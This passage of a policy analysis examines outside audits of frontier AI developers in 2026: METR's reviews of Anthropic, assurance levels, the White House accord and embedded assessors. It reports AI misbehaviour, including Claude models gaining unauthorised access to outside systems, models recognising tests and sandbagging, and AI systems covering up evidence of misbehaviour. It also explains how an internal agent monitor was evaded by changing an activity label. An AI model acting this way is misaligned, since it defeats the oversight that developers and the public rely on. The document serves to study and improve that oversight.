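The AI Act has the same problem wherever its requirements are broad, and its technical standards are supposed to help. According to VDE, a German technical association, a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, will list the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. A lender could still set its own fairness threshold, but a common list would make it harder for the lender to offer a policy document when the assessor needs a test result.

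The two laws also overlap when a company builds an AI system into a very large platform or search engine. The Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the first point of entry for assessing such a system. The quality of those audits will therefore affect how closely anyone examines some widely used AI systems.

### Whether the model should come last

It makes sense to start with the documents, because an assessor needs them to know what to test and can check many claims without the model's parameters. These include the claim in the tuberculosis example and claims about the gap between two groups' approval rates, which Goyal and colleagues found deeper access did little to help estimate. Each additional person with access to the model also increases the risk of theft. A rule that required the parameters in every case would impose this risk on developers even when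 an assessor could judge their systems without them. It would also take up the time of the few assessors who know how to examine a model.

Under Annex VII, an assessor who requests access to the model has to show that other means cannot verify conformity, which is possible without suspecting a specific fault. This answers the main objection, that an assessor might have to know what is wrong before asking. The query-only team in the hidden-objective game had no particular reason to suspect that the model was trying to please reward models, so it could not have justified a request if Annex VII required it to name the suspected fault.

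Tlaie and Farrell's case for deeper access could supply part of the argument. They want evaluators to look for harmful capabilities in a general-purpose model's internals, because the model may behave differently in each setting and no outside test can cover every setting. They are right about the limits of testing but too confident about examining internals, since the investigators in the sandbagging game misjudged most of the models even with the full weights. An assessor should therefore explain both why the tests cannot answer the question and which analysis would.

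The condition that other means "have been exhausted" is harder to meet. A developer can nearly always suggest one more test, and the annex does not define when an alternative stops being reasonable. The wording also implies that the assessor must try other means first, even for a hidden trigger, where ordinary tests will clearly not be enough. This could take weeks before a launch and leave little time to examine the model. A standard could prevent much of this delay by listing in advance the claims that call for access to the model, such as the claim that a downloaded component has not been tampered with. The assessor could then send the reasoned request on the first day and read the documents while waiting for the answer.

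## METR's assessments of frontier developers in 2026

An assessor needs a frontier developer's agreement to see its internal records, unless a regulator can demand them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked under several such agreements in 2026. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies but receives significant amounts of free model usage, so it depends on developers more for access than for income.

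### A pilot with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment in February and March. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written-out reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

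METR assessed each company's situation at a given time, whereas most earlier assessments examined one model at its release. The agents with the most access to a company's systems may be models that the company never releases to the public, so an assessment tied to releases could miss them.

Some of the evidence was METR's own. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended tasks that METR set the agents. The companies supplied other evidence, including private incident reports and statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider with access to a model can repeat a benchmark on it, but has little means of verifying a company's statement about its intentions. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust.

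METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but the companies had no right to approve the report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

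The public report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, METR removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful to readers, but METR decided what was important and acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. It also removed, without any note, several details that supported its main claims.

METR also discloses other concessions. Any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The conclusion therefore covers the four as a group. If one had much weaker safeguards than the others, readers would be unlikely to learn which one from the public report.

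### Producing facts and analysing them

In notes on the LessWrong forum, Buck of Redwood Research separates two kinds of assessment work. Some assessors generate facts, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities or trying to break into a company's systems. Others analyse evidence, much of which the company has supplied, and judge what it implies about risk. Buck classes the pilot as both, and METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage as analysis only.

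Testing a model generates facts about it, while analysis draws conclusions from facts already available. In the credit example, resubmitting 500 applications is testing and reading the lender's fairness report is analysis. A test can mislead because it was badly designed or because the model recognised that it was being tested. An analyst can reason soundly and still reach a wrong conclusion if damaging facts were left out.

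Buck thinks the two call for different skills and sees little reason for one organisation to do both. He expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter, and companies to report the rest. If he is right, most assurance about frontier developers will come from people reading company records and will depend heavily on whether those records are complete.

Buck also distinguishes reports by whether they state the facts behind their conclusions, a distinction that applies to everything METR published about Anthropic. When a report states those facts, readers can dispute its reasoning, even if they must trust the assessor to have recorded the facts honestly. When it relies on unstated facts, readers have to accept the reasoning as well as the facts. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he means no criticism by it and expects to find a better name.

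### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that present arguments about how much risk its models pose, and METR has reviewed parts of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judges the major claims on three fixed dimensions: the adequacy of the information provided, the rigour of the analysis, and the recommendations for reducing risk. This is a structured assessment in the sense used earlier, and it lets METR accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

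In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

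The next report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. The third, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, rests on four narrower claims on topics such as experience with earlier models and the training of the current ones. This structure lets a reviewer dispute one step without rejecting the whole case. A commentary published the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in that rating because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish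 between them.

METR reviewed these two parts of the report under very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, reviewers who know about a veto may soften their wording in advance, and a statement that the company made no redactions cannot rule this out.

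METR had the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive internal data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

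*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes where the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

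The public sentence may have been accurate, but a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean a clear shortfall. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. A public reader could not have noticed the problem, because the sentence contained no visible redaction. METR noticed it because it could compare the two versions.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

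On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of AI, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, who were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Some of the benchmark scores were for unreleased Anthropic models. METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself, so in Buck's terms this was mainly analysis of supplied evidence.

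METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team reached this judgement.

The published part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects how uncertain the benchmark estimate is.

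The estimate is a ratio of two speeds, so it is also sensitive to errors in the earlier one. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was 25% higher than its scores suggest, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR has some reason to worry about this, because the ratio drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR gives two possible explanations for the drop, that Anthropic's early scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

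METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the contributions simply add, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0 in a doubled rate, so Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR was right to give this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the training run, and the experiment may turn out to be useless.

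### What a reader can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's findings did depend on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

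The terms of the year's main assessments varied a good deal.

| Assessment | What METR worked from | What the company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Internal models with raw reasoning; companies' non-public information; METR's own tests | Withhold or anonymise its own information; leave silently | Nothing else important removed, except where noted |
| August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
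| August report, automated research | The private version and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | All important redactions described |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information; decline requests | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

A reader of the acceleration study can still examine the benchmark argument and its weaknesses, but the decisive data, the scores of unreleased models, are the hardest to verify. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the tests on those models, and METR did not rerun them either.

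Readers can look for support in evidence Anthropic does not control. Two weeks later, METR published its own evaluations of public models, which other researchers can also test, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But public models lag behind those Anthropic uses internally, and according to the post's full title, abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

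METR's list of missing evidence also shows which conclusions deserve the most caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This finding matters more to policy than the exact size of the current speed-up, but readers have little beyond METR's word for it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

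The main difficulty here is the uncertainty of METR's judgement, rather than its honesty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine them. Another competent analyst with the same files might have settled on 1.5. The usual remedy is to have someone else repeat the judgement, but the redactions prevent that.

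Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because evidence about what speeds up AI research is almost a set of instructions for doing it. It would be easier to accept if a second outsider had confirmed that each redaction was made for the reasons given.

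METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This left another gap, unrelated to redaction. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that the question is open.

### Testing whether the record understates the risk

All these assessments depend on what the company has noticed and written down. METR has published a proposal for informing the public better about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. An assessor with that aim has to survey the misbehaviour on record and then test whether that record understates the risk.

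Anthropic's experience shows why the second part is needed. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling records to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

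The mistake was in the list of transcripts to scan. Anthropic's coverage would have been 100% if measured against that list, just as the lender's log looked complete until the mailing firm supplied its own count of letters. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

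An outside assessor could carry out the survey with the incident reports and the transcripts behind them. The second part requires much broader access, and reading a random sample of transcripts would not be enough. If the assessor read 3,000 transcripts and found no incidents, by the 3/n rule there could still be incidents in up to 481,000 of the 481 million. To find as few as four cases, the assessor has to search the whole collection or test the company's own search.

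An assessor could test the scan by planting known incidents among the ordinary transcripts. If the scan caught all 60 planted cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind would probably be below 5%. The assessor would need to run the scan, or watch it run, and have an independent list of the systems that produce transcripts. Without the list, the test would have missed the error that Anthropic made. A scan can find only what the logs contain. METR's *Updates* include a warning from October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which is a reason to protect the logging tools as carefully as any other security system.

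Even a complete record of past behaviour would not settle how a model will behave when the stakes are higher or when it believes nobody is testing it. The second part of the assessment therefore also needs experiments on the models, which are subject to the difficulties with evaluation awareness described earlier.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The deeper access produced findings that public evidence could not have. METR learned that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to two than its public wording implied. While preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found an incident it had overlooked. Both findings became public, though they were unflattering to Anthropic.

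Developers can still end the arrangement. METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In the acceleration study, it notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

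A commenter on Buck's notes compared METR's position to Arthur Andersen's, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because the client was too valuable to lose. The comparison is only partly fair, since METR takes no fees from the companies and has published disagreements with them. But an assessor can be as reluctant to lose access as to lose a fee. Buck replied that Redwood would be sorry to lose its official relationships with developers but could survive without them. An assessor in that position can criticize developers more bluntly, but will usually have less access to their systems and information.

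It is also unclear how to treat a company that refuses access. According to Buck, if an assessor gives its best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying silent. Assuming the worst gives companies a reason to open up, but the rating then no longer reflects what the assessor believes, and the company's staff can dismiss it as uninformed. Some people at Google DeepMind reacted this way when the website AI Lab Watch gave the company a poor mark for security because it had disclosed little.

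Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends sharing evidence with evaluators but not with the public, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In the same post, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which the next section covers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued three weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that this is not enough. She writes that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can work in private because they apply standards that others have developed and tested in public. When the evidence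 is private and no such standards exist, the public receives an expert's opinion, and other experts cannot learn from any mistakes in it.

Her argument is strongest for the methods. A developer could publish how it searches for incidents, how it words its staff surveys and how often its scans miss a planted case, while revealing little about how to train a better model. Her argument is weaker for the estimates of algorithmic progress, because publishing the evidence would reveal most of the trade secret. For these estimates, Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, but Congress would need analysts to interpret what it received, and the best qualified may be people who have already worked inside the company.

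## Assurance levels and the 2026 American accord on outside auditors

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could both be called independent, but they justify very different degrees of confidence because METR saw far more internal data for one than for the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences clear to readers. The access levels described earlier, AL1 to AL3, cover what an assessor receives and for how long, while assurance levels also take account of the auditor's methods and independence.

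### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with logits and written-out reasoning; safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on the safeguards; interviews with key staff | Possible now |
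| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; a search for sandbagging; a check that the tested model is the one in use; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
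| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; facilities and staff at short notice | Several independent teams; hardware attestation; taking sample chips apart to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust and can catch only obvious faults. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, which can expose careless safety work or selective reporting of favourable test results, but probably not a secret training run. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but someone who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat still could not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that person. It borrows from arms control verification, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day support an agreement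 between the United States and China.

They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and either of the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still misjudge the company that built it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The company may use a riskier model internally that the auditor never saw, or loosen a filter a week after the test. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests may become dangerous once it has tools and works alone for hours. Strong protection on the public interface achieves little if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server. An AAL-1 audit of a single system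 could miss any of these problems.

The forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 has proved only partly correct. METR's acceleration study at Anthropic had roughly the duration, internal records and interviews that AAL-2 requires, but METR did not test the unreleased models on which the study's conclusion depended.

### One safety claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude:

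> In three weeks of testing through the programming interface, we saw no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. We did not check the company's account of its training or safeguards.

At AAL-2, the conclusion on the same claim might be:

> Over four months, we repeated a sample of the company's cyberattack tests and got similar results. We also ran our own tests with the safeguards removed and looked for signs that the model was hiding abilities. It did not reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack under any condition we tested. The model we tested matches the one customers use. We did not examine other models.

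Both wordings are invented, though the first is similar to an example from Brundage and colleagues. The AAL-1 auditor reports only that nothing contradicted the claim, but an auditor could find the same with a model that recognised the test and underperformed. The AAL-2 auditor states what the tests established and their limits. The search for hidden abilities is probably the weakest part of the AAL-2 conclusion, because the investigators did poorly in the sandbagging game. An auditor who reports such a search should therefore also report how often the method finds deliberately hidden abilities.

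Readers need this kind of background for every conclusion. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that auditors publish it under six headings. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. The cards below, with invented details, would go with the two conclusions above.

| Heading | AAL-1 audit | AAL-2 audit |
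|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | One evaluation group, which the company also pays for training courses | A lead auditor and a security firm, with no other business with the company |
| Scope | One model before release | The model, its safeguards and the decision to release it |
| Method | 400 hacking tasks | 1,500 hacking tasks, some repeated from the company's tests; fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities |
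| Access | Queries and logits | Queries, logits, fine-tuning, test logs and 20 interviews |
| Integrity of the process | The company chose the dates and approved the report | The company could correct facts and redact secrets; the auditor marked each redaction |
| Review | None | A second team rechecked 50 results |

The AAL-1 conclusion omits the payments for training courses and the company's approval of the report, both of which would make a careful reader trust it less. The cards would also be more useful with an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds, for example because the company has given the model new tools.

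### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. Duball gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the steps are voluntary and that the text leaves open the possibility of turning them into law later.

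On 3 December, the companies agreed on the accord's first dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

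The companies therefore have to hire auditors up to a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. Each company also sets its own standards, so it can choose weak ones and pass, like a lender that sets its own fairness threshold. The timetable has no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committee may meet in January before the auditor has found anything.

The timetable also sets no minimum level of access and no duty to publish. A signed contract would meet the December deadline whether the auditor planned to read policy documents for two weeks or test unreleased models for a year. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

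Outsiders can still check some of the accord's commitments. By January, each company should be able to name its auditor, and journalists and investors can ask for the details that belong on an audit card. A company that names its auditor but will not disclose the audit's scope or the auditor's access gives the public little reason for confidence. The commitment to send the auditor's report to a board committee may prove more valuable than the hiring deadline, because the committee has authority over management.

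### What working inside the company adds

A week before the accord, the research organisation GovAI published a more detailed plan for outside scrutiny. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside assessors work in the developer's offices, with access similar to what its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have. The outside assessors would examine live systems, question staff and read internal records.

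An embedded assessment can add to a bundle of evidence by finding flaws that outsiders would probably miss. In METR's first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing one setting gave an agent's activity a different label, so the system no longer covered it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

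A bundle with a valid monitoring record for every session labelled Claude Code would still not have revealed this flaw. METR found it by testing how the software assigned the labels.

Embedded assessors can also follow a model through training. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An assessor who tests only the finished model sees only the end of such a trend, and can miss behaviour that became common and then stopped being visible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from this conclusion too, but the argument about timing holds whoever runs the tests.

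Talking to staff helps an assessor find out how they apply a written procedure and where they think it fails. But staff may be less candid when an outsider is in the room, or may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to compare what they learn from staff, systems and documents.

### Seven choices for an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues organise their proposal around seven questions that a developer and an assessor should settle before starting.

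| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | The monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; the alignment of models | At least these three areas |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
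| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Throughout, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a notice that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
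| Who deals with serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, with government as a later addition |

They recommend continuous work because a developer can change its models, monitors and agents' permissions within weeks. A fixed period can also be too short for the question. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they extended their planned two days on site to six because early drafts of their report had limitations that needed more work. Even then, they could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

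Government inspectors already work on site in other American industries. The nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners maintain a continuous presence at the largest banks. But those inspectors have legal authority, while an embedded AI assessor needs the company's permission to be there. An assessor who stays for years may come to identify with the company, so Charnock et al. suggest that the assessor's colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

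Quarterly reports would let readers see whether the developer had fixed faults from the previous quarter. Under the proposal, developers could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass them, and the assessor would state whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings and disclose only that a review took place. This might attract reluctant companies, but it would let them withhold the reports the public most needs, and the final recommendations do not include it.

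Deeper access also exposes more secrets, but an assessor who must wait before joining a competitor could pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to join one immediately. The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to overcome. Keeping assessors at each of the six companies continuously would leave fewer available for tests before release.

### OpenAI's pilot and the promise of employee-level access

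Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to embedded assessors with continuing access, and Sam Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and plans a second assessment of its monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse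 model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they do not have employee-level access. OpenAI gives them "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Charnock and colleagues propose instead that the developer grant requests for relevant information unless it has a specific reason to refuse. The difference matters because assessors cannot ask for records they do not know about, such as the set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked.

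Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in October. If the logs from those weeks are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo cannot publish it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was withheld without learning what it was. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish facts that only its employees remember.

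OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If so, OpenAI has already gone well beyond the minimum. Apollo's part resembles AAL-2 in its length and access to training data and unreleased models, but the team cannot examine whatever it likes, which AAL-3 would allow.

### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues require more independence at each higher level. At AAL-1, ordinary disclosure of conflicts is enough. At AAL-2, auditors must also observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and must not depend too heavily on one client's money. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors. If the six signatories pay their auditors directly, as the word "hire" suggests, the audits could not reach AAL-3 by this standard, however much access the auditors had.

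AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, sets less strict conditions. It would bar assessors that a frontier company owns or governs, that have other significant business with the company, or that accept payment contingent on their findings, but it would allow an ordinary fee. These conditions can be difficult to apply, as Goodfire's case shows. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's part in the pilot looks like contract work. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that a developer might buy has a reason to please that developer.

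The letter also asks each developer to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This should make honest criticism less risky for each organisation, because outsiders would notice if a developer dropped its harshest assessor and kept the others.

Staff moves between developers and assessors are harder to avoid. A commenter on Gabriel Alfour's essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* points out that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. The commenter is more troubled by assessors' fear of losing access if they speak out, which payment from an independent fund would not remove.

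### Whether findings change what companies do

Even a well-paid, independent assessor working on site may produce nothing useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. The warning in its title is sound, since irrelevant material weakened the audit reports in Yoo's experiment with white-box evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which assessors start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. That gives them a definite question, but a developer can leave its weakest point out of its claims, so assessors also need time to pursue unexpected findings.

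Alfour's more basic objection, as Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises it, is that even a perfectly reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it. Apollo partly agrees, writing that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

There is some evidence that companies act on auditors' findings. In March, METR found a bug that left some of the calls between Anthropic's agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But the fix was easy and in Anthropic's interest. A finding that would delay a launch by three months would be a much better test.

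The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* draws on public evidence of how companies have responded to evaluations. Such evidence can understate or overstate the effect of an evaluation, because a company may fix a fault without announcing it, or credit an assessor with a change it had already planned. Charnock and colleagues' proposal would produce better data by having developers publish which recommendations they accept, a timetable for carrying them out, their reasons for rejecting the others, and regular updates. After a year, anyone could count how many costly recommendations a company had carried out.

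Voluntary schemes also put participating companies at a disadvantage. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI assessor's notes could also be disclosed in a lawsuit. A company that refuses assessment avoids this risk. A legal duty to be assessed would expose every company to it. European law already requires outside assessment of certain high-risk systems, and the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to commission an independent compliance audit every year, although each company writes its own safety framework.
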